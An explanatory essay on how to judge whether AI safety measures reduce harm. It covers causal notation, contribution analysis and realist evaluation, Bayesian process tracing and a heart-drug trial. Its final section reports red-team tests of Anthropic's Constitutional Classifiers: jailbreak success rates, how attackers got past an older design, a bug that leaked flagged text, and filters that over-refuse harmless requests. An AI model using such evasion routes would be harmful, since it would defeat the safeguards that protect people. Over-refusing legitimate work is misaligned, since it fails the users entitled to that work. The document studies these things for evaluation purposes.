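# How to tell whether an AI safety measure reduced harm: evaluation by mechanism and evaluation against a counterfactual

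## What it means to say that a safety measure reduced harm

A safety measure is any step that a developer, platform or government takes to reduce harm from an AI system. Examples include software that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot, a developer's decision to offer a model only to vetted customers, and a law against fake sexual images of real people. Evaluation means finding out whether the measure reduced harm and by how much. Harm can fall for reasons unrelated to the measure, and it can keep rising even when the measure works as designed, so evaluators can learn little from a count of harm alone. They mainly use two methods, both older than modern AI. In theory-based evaluation, they test each link in the chain of causes through which the designers expected the measure to work. In counterfactual evaluation, they estimate how much harm would have occurred without the measure and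 compare that with the harm that did occur.

### From the request to the injury

In an invented but ordinary case, a website makes pictures from written instructions and uploaded photographs. Some users upload a photograph of a woman they know and ask for a nude version. The company adds a content filter that scores each request and each finished picture and blocks whatever looks like a sexual image of a real person. The company wants to prevent the injury to the woman, which comes several steps after the request. A user makes a request, the model produces a picture, the user posts it or threatens to, and she suffers for it at school or at work, or pays a blackmailer. The filter acts between the request and the picture and has no control over the later steps.

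A rough formula for the harm that passes through the website is

H = R × p × s × v

where R is the number of requests, p the probability that a request yields a picture, s the probability that the user shares the picture, and v the average injury from a shared picture. If the filter lowers p from 0.9 to 0.09, H falls by nine tenths, provided that R, s and v stay where they were. Total harm falls by nine tenths only if, in addition, users have no other source of such pictures. Neither condition is safe to assume.

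First, users try again after the filter blocks them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that people can sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. If each attempt has an independent 9% chance of success, a user who makes twenty attempts has about an 85% chance of getting a picture. The company's logs would show the filter stopping 91% of requests, even though most users who tried twenty times got a picture.

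Users also switch to other tools, which evaluators call displacement. Many image generators have open weights, meaning that their developers have published the model's parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model at home. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that altered open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Even a perfect filter on a commercial website would not affect those generators.

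The reduction in harm also depends on whom the filter stops. The people who give up after one refusal may be mostly the curious, who would have looked at the picture and deleted it, while those who persist may have a grudge. In that case s is higher among the requests that get through than it was among all requests before the filter, and harm falls by less than p does.

Counting the filter's refusals can also underestimate the harm it prevented. Someone who has heard that the website blocks such requests may never make one, and the log only records requests that people make.

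A company can observe the share of harmful requests that its filter blocks, but this is a proxy outcome, a quantity that evaluators measure in place of harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of what a model puts out from tests of what people then do with it, and cautions that many of the metrics in use are proxies for the risk itself. Sometimes evaluators have no alternative, since they can't carry out a biological attack to see whether a chatbot helps. Injuries from fake intimate images could in principle be counted, but Bengio and colleagues describe the data on the prevalence and severity of criminal uses of AI-generated content, including these images, as limited, even though such uses are well documented.

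### The effect, and the half of it that nobody observes

The effect of a measure is the harm with it minus the harm without it, other things being equal. Statisticians write this in a notation that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and Donald Rubin in 1974. Y(1) is the harm that occurs if the measure is in place, Y(0) the harm that occurs if it is not, and the effect is

Y(1) − Y(0)

A negative number means that the measure reduced harm.

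Suppose that victims reported 100 fake images in the year before the website installed its filter and 120 in the year after. The filter may still have reduced harm, because image generators got better and cheaper in the meantime and more people learned to use them. If the count would have reached 150 without the filter, the effect is 120 − 150 = −30, so the filter prevented thirty cases even though the total rose. The 150 is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the measure. We can observe Y(1), the count with the filter, but not Y(0), the count without it, because the filter was on that year. In 1986, Paul Holland, another statistician, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and more data of the same kind do not solve it.

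What evaluators can often estimate is an average. Let i stand for one of N units, which may be people, websites, regions or weeks. The average effect is

(1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

This helps because the average of Y(1) can come from some units and the average of Y(0) from others, as long as the two groups are alike. When they are not, a simple comparison goes wrong in a way that one can write down. Let D = 1 mark the websites with a filter and D = 0 those without, let E stand for an average, and read the upright bar as "among". Then

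E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + ( E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0] )

The left side is the observed difference in harm. The first term on the right is the average effect of the filter on the websites that have one, and the term in parentheses is the gap in harm that would have existed without the filter. If the websites that install filters are the ones with the worst abuse, the gap is positive and can hide a real benefit. If they are conscientious websites that already had little abuse, the gap is negative and makes a useless filter look effective. Assigning filters at random makes the gap zero on average. With any other method, evaluators have to show that the gap is small or find a way to subtract it.

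An average can also hide opposing effects. The mean effect would be zero if filters did nothing, or if they protected some women but harmed others by driving persistent users to a website that publishes whatever they make. The notation also requires that harm on one website depend only on whether that website has a filter. If blocked users move from a website with a filter to one without, the second website no longer shows how much harm would occur without filters, and the comparison counts harm that has moved as harm prevented.

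The effect of a measure also depends on what "without" it means. Without this filter, the company might have done nothing or used a simple list of forbidden words, and the filter's effect is different against each baseline. In debates over open weights, the same subtraction appears as "marginal risk", which Bengio and colleagues define as how much a release adds to the risk already posed by existing models and other technologies. They point out that small additions can add up over time. Each release may look harmless against a baseline that includes all the previous ones.

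### Two approaches and their questions

The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (May 2026) is the guidance that British ministries use to evaluate their policies. Its definitions of the two approaches apply unchanged to AI safety measures, because they aren't specific to public spending.

Counterfactual evaluation infers a measure's impact from a statistical comparison with a group or period that the measure did not affect. Outcomes in that group or period provide an estimate of Y(0). The UK Government discusses this kind of evaluation under the heading of experimental and quasi-experimental approaches. Evaluators assign the measure at random in an experiment, whereas in a quasi-experiment events, rules or timing determine who gets it. If the website had switched on its filter in one country six months before another, an evaluator could compare victims' reports in the two countries over those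 months.

Theory-based evaluation starts from a theory of change, a written account of how the measure is supposed to reduce harm and what must be true for it to work. Evaluators then check whether the evidence for each step is strong enough and whether they can rule out other explanations for the outcome. For the website, they would ask whether the filter caught the requests it was built to catch, whether the people it stopped gave up or turned to a rival, and whether fewer pictures circulated afterwards. They would also ask whether something else, such as a police raid on the forum where users traded the pictures, explains the drop just as well.

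Evaluators use the counterfactual approach to estimate how much a safety measure reduced harm, and the theory-based approach to find out whether, how and why it contributed to the reduction. These aims overlap somewhat, since theory-based evaluators also care about the size of a change, and the UK Government accepts that some of their methods can quantify it. Typically, though, they end up with some confidence that the measure helped, but no single estimate of its effect.

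The estimated effect is also incomplete, because it doesn't show why a measure failed. Suppose a careful comparison of the two countries finds no effect. The company may never have installed the filter in its phone app, where most of the requests came from, or it may have installed the filter everywhere and the users left for another service. The estimate is zero in both cases, but in the first the company should add the filter to the app, and in the second it should probably spend its money on something else. To tell which happened, evaluators have to examine the steps between installing the filter and reducing harm.

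Occasionally, evaluators need neither approach. The UK Government gives the example of a project that brings a water supply to a village. If households then spend less time fetching water, the project is the reason, and a comparison village would add nothing. This reasoning is sound only when evaluators can be confident that nothing else would have changed. Few AI safety measures meet that condition, because the models, their users and the competing services all change within months.

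### Attribution and contribution

Attribution means assigning a change, or a stated part of it, to the measure. Contribution is the weaker claim that the measure was one of the causes of the change. The UK Government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) includes determining attribution among the tasks of evaluation, along with determining "additionality", the part of an outcome that would not have happened anyway. Many theory-based methods have the more modest aim of establishing that a measure contributed to a change, without showing that it caused the whole change.

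A measure can contribute to a fall in harm even when no single share of the fall can be attributed to it. Suppose that reports of fake images fall by 40 in a year in which the website installed its filter and parliament made sharing such images a crime. If either step alone would have been enough to stop the people concerned, removing just one would bring back no cases. The effect of each, given the other, is therefore zero, although together they prevented 40 cases. Now suppose instead that the two work only in combination, because the filter drives users to a single forum and the law lets the police close it. Removing either one would bring back all 40 cases, so each has an effect of −40 and the two effects add up to twice the fall. The filter has a single share of the fall only when the effect of each step is the same with or without the other.

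When either step would have sufficed, a theory-based evaluator might find good evidence that the filter stopped people who were about to make a picture, and so conclude that it contributed. A counterfactual evaluator who could somehow observe the same year without the filter would report no effect. Both would be right. The counterfactual finding is more useful to someone deciding whether to keep paying for the filter while the law stays in force, but evidence about how the filter works is more useful to someone in a country with no such law. A filter can also count as having contributed however small its effect, even if it deterred only three people in a million.

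### Where the two approaches come from

Both approaches began outside technology. In 1963 the American psychologists Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley published *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* as a chapter in a handbook on research into teaching. They examined which rival explanations each of sixteen study designs could exclude, such as an outside event during the study, the pupils' natural development, a change in the test, or the tendency of extreme scores to drift back towards the average. Critics still use their list when someone credits a measure with a fall in harm. Theory-based evaluation developed partly in reaction to studies in this tradition that found no effect and left the reason unexplained. In *Evaluation Research* (1972), the sociologist Carol Weiss urged evaluators to spell out the theory behind a programme, so that they could tell whether it had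 failed because the theory was wrong or because the programme was carried out badly. Huey-Tsyh Chen and Peter Rossi argued for "theory-driven" evaluation in articles of 1980 and 1983. They objected to "black box" studies, which record a programme's inputs and outcomes but not what happens in between. They accepted experiments but wanted a theory to guide them.

### What is known about AI safeguards

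Whether AI safety measures reduce harm is still an open question. In the November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues concluded that the overall effectiveness of current safeguards and company safety frameworks "in protecting against mounting potential harms remains uncertain". They attributed this to a shortage of shared metrics and evaluation methods, and to rapid development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions. Three months later, in the 2026 report, which covers research published before December 2025, they listed "limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across diverse real-world uses" among the main problems for policymakers.

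A measure whose effect on harm is uncertain may still be effective. The same 2026 report rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and the risk of misuse, though it notes that some attacks get past them. That rating is probably compatible with the uncertainty, because most testing covers the early links of the chain, where researchers send a model hostile prompts and count the harmful responses. Much less is known about what happens after the model produces the text or image.

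Developers' own records do little to fill the gap. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls corresponded to real-world outcomes. Other studies in the update found that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation. Bengio and colleagues also considered it too early to judge in detail how the first laws imposing duties on AI developers, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, would affect risks. They ask for more access to data on how people use deployed models. In the case of the website, those data would cover the requests and refusals, but any records of the injuries would be in the files of schools, helplines and the police.

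## Judging a measure by its documented mechanism

We can't observe what would have happened last year without the website's filter, but the filter, its users and the police all leave records. Theory-based evaluators use those records to reconstruct how a change came about. The UK Government describes their work in five steps. They write a theory of change and rival explanations, collect evidence that can distinguish between them, have outsiders challenge both the theory and the evidence, revise the theory, and then decide whether, how and when the measure works. They may repeat the middle steps several times.

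Suppose the company behind the image website turns on its filter in March, and in June the police raid a forum where users trade pictures. Reports of fake nude images to a victims' helpline fall from about twelve a month to about eight by the autumn. The company wants to credit its filter with the drop.

### The theory, its rivals and their traces

The theory of change for the filter makes five assumptions. The filter covers every route to the image model, including the phone app. It recognises the requests and pictures that the company wants to block. Users it refuses don't get a picture by rewording the request, and they don't get one from another service. Some of those who give up would have shared the picture, so fewer women are harmed.

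Any of these steps can fail even if the others work. The UK Government therefore suggests also writing a "negative programme theory", which lists reasons the steps might not happen. For instance, the app might run an older version of the software, the filter might miss requests in Polish, or forum members might, within days of the launch, post a wording that gets past the filter.

Rival explanations could also account for the fall from twelve reports to eight. The police raid may have scattered the people who shared the most pictures. Users may have moved to software they run at home and begun sharing in private groups, where the women never find the pictures, so reports fell but harm did not. The helpline may have introduced a longer form that discourages callers. Evaluators then work out what they should see in the records if each explanation is true.

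| Evidence | The filter reduced harm | The raid reduced harm | Users moved and shared privately | The helpline recorded fewer cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When reports start to fall | Soon after March | Soon after June | Gradually after March | When the form changed |
| Share of reported pictures traceable to the website | Falls | Stays about the same | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Forum questions about home-run software | Little change | Fall with the rest of the forum | Rise after March | Little change |
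| The helpline's reports of other kinds of abuse | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fall as well |

No single row of the table separates all four explanations. A falling share of traceable pictures is equally consistent with a filter that worked and one that drove users to other software, so evaluators need the forum questions to choose between those two. The most useful evidence is what would differ between explanations, and the table shows evaluators where to find it before they conduct any interviews.

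### Evidence, critics and revision

The UK Government accepts almost any kind of evidence at the next step, including published research, expert opinion, public statements and interviews. Evaluators can also run an experiment within the framework to test one link. For the filter, they would take the company's logs of requests and refusals, test the filter with their own requests, read the forum, and interview users, helpline staff and police officers. The sources should have different weaknesses. The company has a reason to make its logs look good. The helpline doesn't, but it knows only about victims who call. If both sources point to March, their agreement is stronger evidence than two matching reports from the company would be.

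Evaluators then show the theory and the evidence to people who see the problem from other sides. A helpline worker might point out that pupils stopped calling because schools began handling such cases themselves in April, a rival explanation that nobody at the company would have thought of. An engineer might mention that the app had no filter until May.

Both remarks change the theory. If most requests came through the app, reports should have begun to fall after May, not March. Evaluators can always adjust a theory until it fits what they have already seen, so they should test the revised version on evidence they did not use to revise it, such as the dates on which individual app users received the update.

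Evaluators usually reach a narrower conclusion than the claim they set out to test. They might find that the filter contributed to a fall in pictures that app users made of people they knew, that it had little effect on the forum's traders, and that a company with a similar app could expect a similar result.

### Contribution analysis

Several named methods follow this general procedure but differ in which steps they emphasise. John Mayne, formerly of the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, developed contribution analysis for managers who can't run an experiment. His 2008 brief *Contribution Analysis*, published by the agricultural research initiative ILAC, gives four conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to a result. The theory of change must be plausible and accepted by at least some of the key people. Staff must have carried out the planned activities. The expected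 chain of results must have occurred. Evaluators must also have assessed other influences and either shown that they made no significant contribution or recognised how much they contributed.

Mayne's procedure has six steps. Evaluators define the causal question, develop the theory of change, including its risks, gather existing evidence, assemble a "contribution story" and look for its weak points, collect new evidence on those points, and revise the story. For the filter, evaluators start with the company's logs and the helpline's monthly counts, and conduct interviews only if the weak link turns out to be what users did after a refusal.

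In the first step, Mayne asks evaluators to check whether an important contribution is plausible, given the size of the programme and of the problem. If it isn't, the evaluation can end there. For example, if the helpline could trace only one report in fifty to this website before March, the filter can't explain a fall of a third, however well it works.

He also distinguishes between results that a programme controls directly, results that it influences through contact with people, and results that it influences only indirectly. The company controls whether a picture appears on the screen, influences what the user does next, and only indirectly influences whether a woman is hurt. The depth of a contribution analysis depends on how far along this range the evidence goes.

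In a "minimalist" analysis, evaluators confirm only that the programme delivered its outputs, and they rely on the theory for the rest. In Mayne's example, evaluators who confirm that nurses gave vaccinations can assume immunity, because earlier programmes have established that link. No similar body of research connects the number of pictures an image filter blocks to a reduction in harm, so evaluators would also have to show that users changed their behaviour because of the filter. In the most demanding version, they would also measure some of the final outcomes, here the reports from victims, and test the assumptions that connect those outcomes to the filter.

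Few organisations can do this for every claim they make. In their review, *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, Nielsen and Lemire (2026) quote two practitioners, Delahais and Toulemonde, who found the method so demanding that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". Mayne first proposed contribution analysis in 1999 as a way to make monitoring data more useful, and only later presented it as an alternative to counterfactual designs. Nielsen and Lemire also call for quality standards. Without them, a company could describe almost any favourable account of its own filter as a contribution analysis.

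HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), the technical companion to the British guidance, adds that contribution analysis works on average effects, so evaluators shouldn't use it when they expect different outcomes for different groups. Outcomes probably do differ between groups of people who use an image generator.

### Realist evaluation

Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley designed their method for this situation. In *Realistic Evaluation* (1997) they proposed that evaluators ask what works, for whom and in what circumstances. HM Treasury gives their formula as

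Context + Mechanism = Outcome

The plus sign in the formula means that a mechanism produces an outcome only in a suitable context. In an earlier edition of its guidance, the UK Government defined a mechanism as people's reasoning and choices when they face a policy measure. The filter itself is therefore not the mechanism, and its refusals reduce harm only through how users interpret and respond to them.

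Realist evaluators would therefore write several small theories about the filter. A fifteen-year-old tries the app on a classmate's photograph out of curiosity, reads that the request involves a real person and may be illegal, gets scared and deletes the app. A man who wants to humiliate a former partner treats the same message as a technical obstacle and spends the evening rewording his request. A trader on the forum has paying customers, so the refusal costs him money, and he installs software at home. All three get the same message from the same filter, but their contexts differ, which leads to different reasoning and different outcomes.

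Evaluators need to look for different evidence depending on the theory. If refusals work by frightening young users, those users should stop after one refusal, and more often when the message mentions the law than when it reports a generic error. If the former partner treats refusals as obstacles, his requests should become more indirect over the evening. The trader's customers might be able to say whether his supply was ever interrupted. The method doesn't require a particular way of collecting data, so evaluators can use logs, interviews or an experiment with two versions of the message.

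HM Treasury recommends realist evaluation for pilots, programmes with mixed results, and measures being considered for new settings. Extension to new settings matters for filters because developers copy them from one another. A rival company with older, more determined users could learn from the evaluation that the same filter would be less effective for it. But the method takes a lot of time and subject knowledge, and it may not yield an average net effect. The finding that curious teenagers give up and traders don't is of limited use to a minister who needs to know how many of the pictures in circulation come from each group.

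### Process tracing

In process tracing, evaluators examine a single case of change and test whether a proposed mechanism explains it. The method suits a measure that was taken once, in one place, with nothing comparable nearby. HM Treasury cites an evaluation in Ghana in which Befani and Stedman-Bryce used process tracing to test whether a civil society campaign on health care had influenced government policy. They could not average over many cases because there was only one government and one campaign.

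The method depends on sorting evidence by what it can prove. A hoop test is one that a theory has to pass to survive. If the filter contributed to the fall in harm, then the share of nude requests that produce a picture should have dropped before the reports did. Logs showing that the filter blocked almost nothing until October would nearly rule out the theory. Passing the test would support the theory much less strongly than failing would count against it, since the filter could have blocked requests from March onwards while the raid caused the entire fall in harm.

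A smoking-gun test, by contrast, strongly supports a theory if passed but does not rule it out if failed. Suppose the police examine the computers of forum members they arrested in June and find that several stopped making pictures within days of the filter's launch, three months before the raid, and had installed no other image software. That would be hard to explain if the filter had made no difference. If the police find no such evidence, the theory could still be true, because the people who gave up in March may never have belonged to the forum.

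HM Treasury also describes a "straw in the wind", evidence that moves the probability only slightly in either direction. Angry reviews of the app in the spring would be an example. They are a little more likely if the filter was stopping people, but users write angry reviews for many reasons.

Evidence that one mechanism worked doesn't rule out another, so both the filter and the raid may have reduced harm. Evaluators should test the claim that the filter contributed against the claim that it did not. If they instead treat the filter and the raid as rival explanations, they may take proof that the raid worked as proof that the filter failed.

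### Putting probabilities on the evidence

Some evaluators express the strength of such tests in numbers, using a theorem named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. Let H be the claim that the filter contributed to a fall in harm, and E a piece of evidence. They need three inputs: the probability of H before they saw the evidence, called the prior, and the probabilities of finding E if H is true and if H is false. The last two are called likelihoods. Then

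P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [ P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H) ]

Start with even odds, so P(H) = 0.5. The first piece of evidence is the hoop test, in which the logs show that successful nude requests dropped before the reports did. If the filter contributed, evaluators would almost certainly find this, so they put the likelihood at 0.95, leaving some room for faulty logs. If it did not contribute, they might well find it anyway, because a filter can block pictures without reducing harm. They put that likelihood at 0.6. The result is

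0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 0.61

The drop in the logs, the company's best-documented achievement, raises the probability from 50% to 61%. If the logs had shown no drop, the same formula with 0.05 and 0.4 would have given 11%.

Next comes the evidence from the police computers. Even if the filter contributed, the police might easily have found nothing useful, so the likelihood is only 0.3. If the filter did not contribute, the find would be very surprising, and the evaluators put its likelihood at 0.02. With 0.61 as the new starting point,

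0.61 × 0.3 / (0.61 × 0.3 + 0.39 × 0.02) ≈ 0.96

The unlikely find moved the probability much further than the expected one because the size of the change depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is about 1.6 for the logs and 15 for the computers. If the police had looked and found nothing, the probability would have fallen only from 61% to 53%.

The evaluators were 96% confident that the filter made some contribution, which could be very small. The figure doesn't mean that the filter removed 96% of the harm.

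The inputs to this calculation are seldom exact. According to HM Treasury, evaluators may take the likelihoods from data, computer simulations or people's judgements, which they combine by discussion or by a formula. Data might exist for the logs, if other companies have published what happened when they installed filters. There are no data on how often forum members abandon a hobby within days of a filter's launch for unrelated reasons, so the 0.02 is a guess, and the final confidence depends heavily on it. If the true figure is 0.1, the result is 83% instead of 96%. If the evaluators had also started from a prior of 10%, perhaps because they thought most filters fail, they would end at about 35%.

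Small likelihoods of this kind are especially hard to defend because "not H" covers every way the filter could have made no difference, including ways nobody has considered. For example, the forum members may have moved to another website that leaves nothing on their computers, and the police would then find the same thing as if the members had given up. If this possibility makes up a fifth of "not H" and the find has a likelihood of 0.3 under it, the overall likelihood under "not H" becomes 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.076. The final probability drops to 86%, and the remaining doubt more than triples.

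The two pieces of evidence must also be independent, which means that once we know whether H is true, finding one doesn't make the other more likely. A company log and a police search are probably close to independent. But if the police had used the company's log to decide when each member stopped, part of the second finding would repeat the first, and multiplying the two would count that part twice.

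The probabilities are more useful for finding where people disagree than for the final figure. A sceptic who rejects the 96% has to say which input is wrong, and can then argue about whether forum members often quit in March.

### When the effect is visible without a comparison

The UK Government uses the term "direct observation of impact" for cases where evaluators need no comparison group, such as a village water supply that shortens people's walk to fetch water. The example comes from White (2009), who warns in *Some Reflections On Current Debates In Impact Evaluation* against confusing counterfactuals with control groups. The village has no control group, but evaluators still rely on the counterfactual that people would have kept walking as far as before without the new supply. They could not assume this if another charity had been about to drill a well nearby.

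If we look only at the model's output, we can tell what would have happened without an image filter. Engineers can rerun a blocked request through the same model with the same settings and the filter switched off, and see the picture that would have appeared. Because only the filter differs between the two runs, the company can justifiably claim, without any statistics, that its filter stopped that picture.

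The claim that the same block reduced harm fails the condition. Without the filter, the user would have had the picture at nine in the evening. With the filter, he may have it at ten from another website, depending on his persistence and on what other companies offer, and the engineers can't reconstruct either. Similarly, observers in the village can see that the walk is shorter, but anyone who claims that the tap made the children healthier also has to consider the new clinic and the good harvest.

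### Finding the theory one started with

Critics of these methods worry that evaluators who start with a theory will end up confirming it. Howard White, in *Can we do small n impact evaluations?*, discusses this risk in studies with too few cases for statistical analysis. Bias can enter when evaluators interpret what people tell them and when they choose which results to present. White grants that quantitative studies have biases too, but he points out that their practitioners have developed methods for handling them and judge designs by how well they do this. He wants evaluators to develop and agree on comparable methods for small studies.

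The people evaluators interview also have biases. The engineers who built the filter want it to have worked, and a user who admits that he asked for nude pictures of a colleague has a strong incentive to say he has stopped.

Defenders reply that the methods include protections, if evaluators use them. White and Phillips (2012), in *Addressing attribution of cause and effect in small n impact evaluations*, compared several approaches, including the three described above, and found that a number of them share a core in which evaluators set out rival hypotheses and verify the causal chain. In contribution tracing, which combines process tracing with Bayesian updating, the participants hold a "trial" to agree what would prove or disprove the claim, and "critical friends" argue for the other explanations. HM Treasury credits this arrangement with reducing confirmation bias.

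Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the filter worked has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no amount of it changes the probability that the filter worked. Ten internal memos about how carefully the engineers tuned the filter are therefore not evidence that it reduced harm. But this check and the review by critical friends work only if evaluators can see the unfavourable evidence. If the company decides which logs to hand over, it has selected the evidence before the critical friends see any of it, and they can't correct for that.

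### The missing effect size

The lack of a precise effect size is a serious problem for a company choosing between a filter and ten more human moderators. A filter also refuses some requests from medical illustrators and painters, and nobody can weigh those refusals against a benefit of unknown size.

One reply is that many decisions can be made without knowing the size of the effect. If evaluators find that the app had no filter, the company should install one, whatever the exact effect on the website was. The UK Government makes a similar case for complex settings, where theory-based methods can confirm that a measure had an effect in the desired direction even if nobody can determine its size.

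Evaluators can sometimes set an upper limit on the harm prevented, too. If the helpline traced four of its twelve monthly reports to this website before March, the filter is unlikely to have prevented more than four a month, unless the website's use would otherwise have grown. Evaluators can also build a simulation from the links they have measured, using earlier studies for the rest. The resulting estimate depends on every assumption in the model. For the filter, the least certain assumption would be how many users go elsewhere, and it would strongly affect the estimate.

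### When the links hold and harm rises

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, an American study of heart patients in the late 1980s, makes it harder to claim that these methods can at least establish the direction of an effect. People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and doctors knew that survivors with many of them were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

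The investigators recruited survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a portable recorder counted the beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by then (75%). Only these patients went on to the main trial, so the investigators had checked the first link of the theory in every patient before the comparison began. They then assigned the patients at random to the active drug or a placebo.

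After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs should have prevented, were together 3.6 times as common on the drugs. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised, 63 of 755 patients had died on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

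A careful theory-based evaluator could have suspected the danger. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report with a literature review, notes that safety data from the first half of the 1980s had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. A good negative theory would have included that possibility. But the evaluator could hardly have found out whether this harm outweighed the benefit of suppressing extra beats. The drugs would be expected to suppress those beats whether they saved patients or killed them, so evidence of suppression had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether the drugs saved lives. The deaths would not have settled the question either, because people who have had a heart attack often die of heart trouble. A doctor who lost one patient in thirteen would have blamed the disease. The 7.7% death rate among treated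 patients became alarming only when compared with the 3.0% rate in the placebo group.

Mechanisms still matter after the trial, because doctors had to decide which other patients its result applied to. The investigators described this as unknown. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, argues that doctors extended the finding to forms of heart disease that the trial had not studied. Doctors could not tell from a randomised comparison alone whether this was right, which is one reason some philosophers and evaluators want evidence of a mechanism as well as a comparison to support a causal claim.

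A filter could fail in the same way as the heart drugs. Suppose that 1,000 users each make one nude picture a month on the website. The filter blocks all these pictures, and 900 users give up for good. The other 100 install software at home, where pictures are free and nobody keeps a log, and each makes twenty a month. The website's output has fallen from 1,000 pictures a month to none, and interviews would confirm that nine in ten users have quit, but the total has doubled to 2,000 a month. Evaluators who followed only the users who quit would report a success. To discover the increase, they would have to find the 100 who switched to home software, or count the pictures in circulation and estimate how many there would have been without the filter.

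## Tests of content filters, and what they say about harm

Developers and outside researchers usually test a content filter by measuring the share of harmful requests it blocks, the share of harmless requests it refuses, and how long a determined person takes to get past it.

A developer can improve any one of these figures by letting another get worse. A filter that refused everything would block every harmful request. Lowering the threshold score for blocking a request stops more requests from would-be poisoners, but also more from pupils with chemistry homework. The share of harmful requests blocked means little unless we also know the share of harmless requests refused at the same threshold.

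Low refusal rates can mislead because developers often calculate them over all their traffic, nearly all of which is harmless. Suppose a filter refuses 500 of a million requests, or 0.05%, and 20 of the million came from people who wanted help with a weapon. Even if the filter caught all 20, the other 480 refusals would be mistakes. Those mistakes probably fall mostly on chemists and biologists, who could have far more than 0.05% of their requests refused.

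The share of harmful requests a filter blocks also depends on who wrote them. Plainly worded requests are easy to stop, so developers pay people to attack the filter, a practice called red teaming. These testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get the model to give a forbidden answer.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, has published unusually detailed tests of its own filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter made of two language models, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the chatbot's answer. The name refers to a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers had another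 model write examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, translated and disguised many of them, and trained the two classifiers on the result. The classifier that reads the answer updates its estimate of whether the content is forbidden after each word fragment, and can stop the chatbot mid-sentence.

Sharma and colleagues designed the filter to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. They reasoned that a novice who wants to build a weapon needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a single success is of little use. They argued for this theory of how the filter would reduce harm but did not test it.

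The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offered up to $15,000, and set ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. From usage logs, they estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When the researchers required roughly the full detail, nobody got more than six. One tester seemed to succeed because a software error kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it. The classifier had worked, but a criminal would still have received the text.

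The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers trained a more lenient version and tested it automatically. This version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from its training, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. The refusal rate on Anthropic's real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not on this version with its tolerable refusal rate.

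The researchers ran the same kind of attack with the classifiers on and off, so they had a real counterfactual for the chatbot's output. About 86 in 100 attempts succeeded when the chatbot relied only on its own training, and fewer than 5 in 100 succeeded with the classifiers on, a reduction of roughly 94%.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that attackers had found ways past the older design, partly because it checked each answer without the request that prompted it. The new classifier reads the two together. To save money, a cheaper check runs first, applying a simple formula to the chatbot's internal activity as it writes. Only the traffic it flags as suspicious, about 5.5%, goes on to the classifier. Testers attacked four systems in turn. A "serious weakness" here means an attack that drew answers to more than five of eight test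 questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' attempts | Weaknesses per thousand attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
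| Final version with the cheap internal check | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version looks nearly four times as robust as the oldest, but the evidence for that is thin. At the oldest version's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the test questions and the payments between some rounds. They compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but compared with the 0.073% in their own table, the improvement is about a third. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the final version needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the older pair did.

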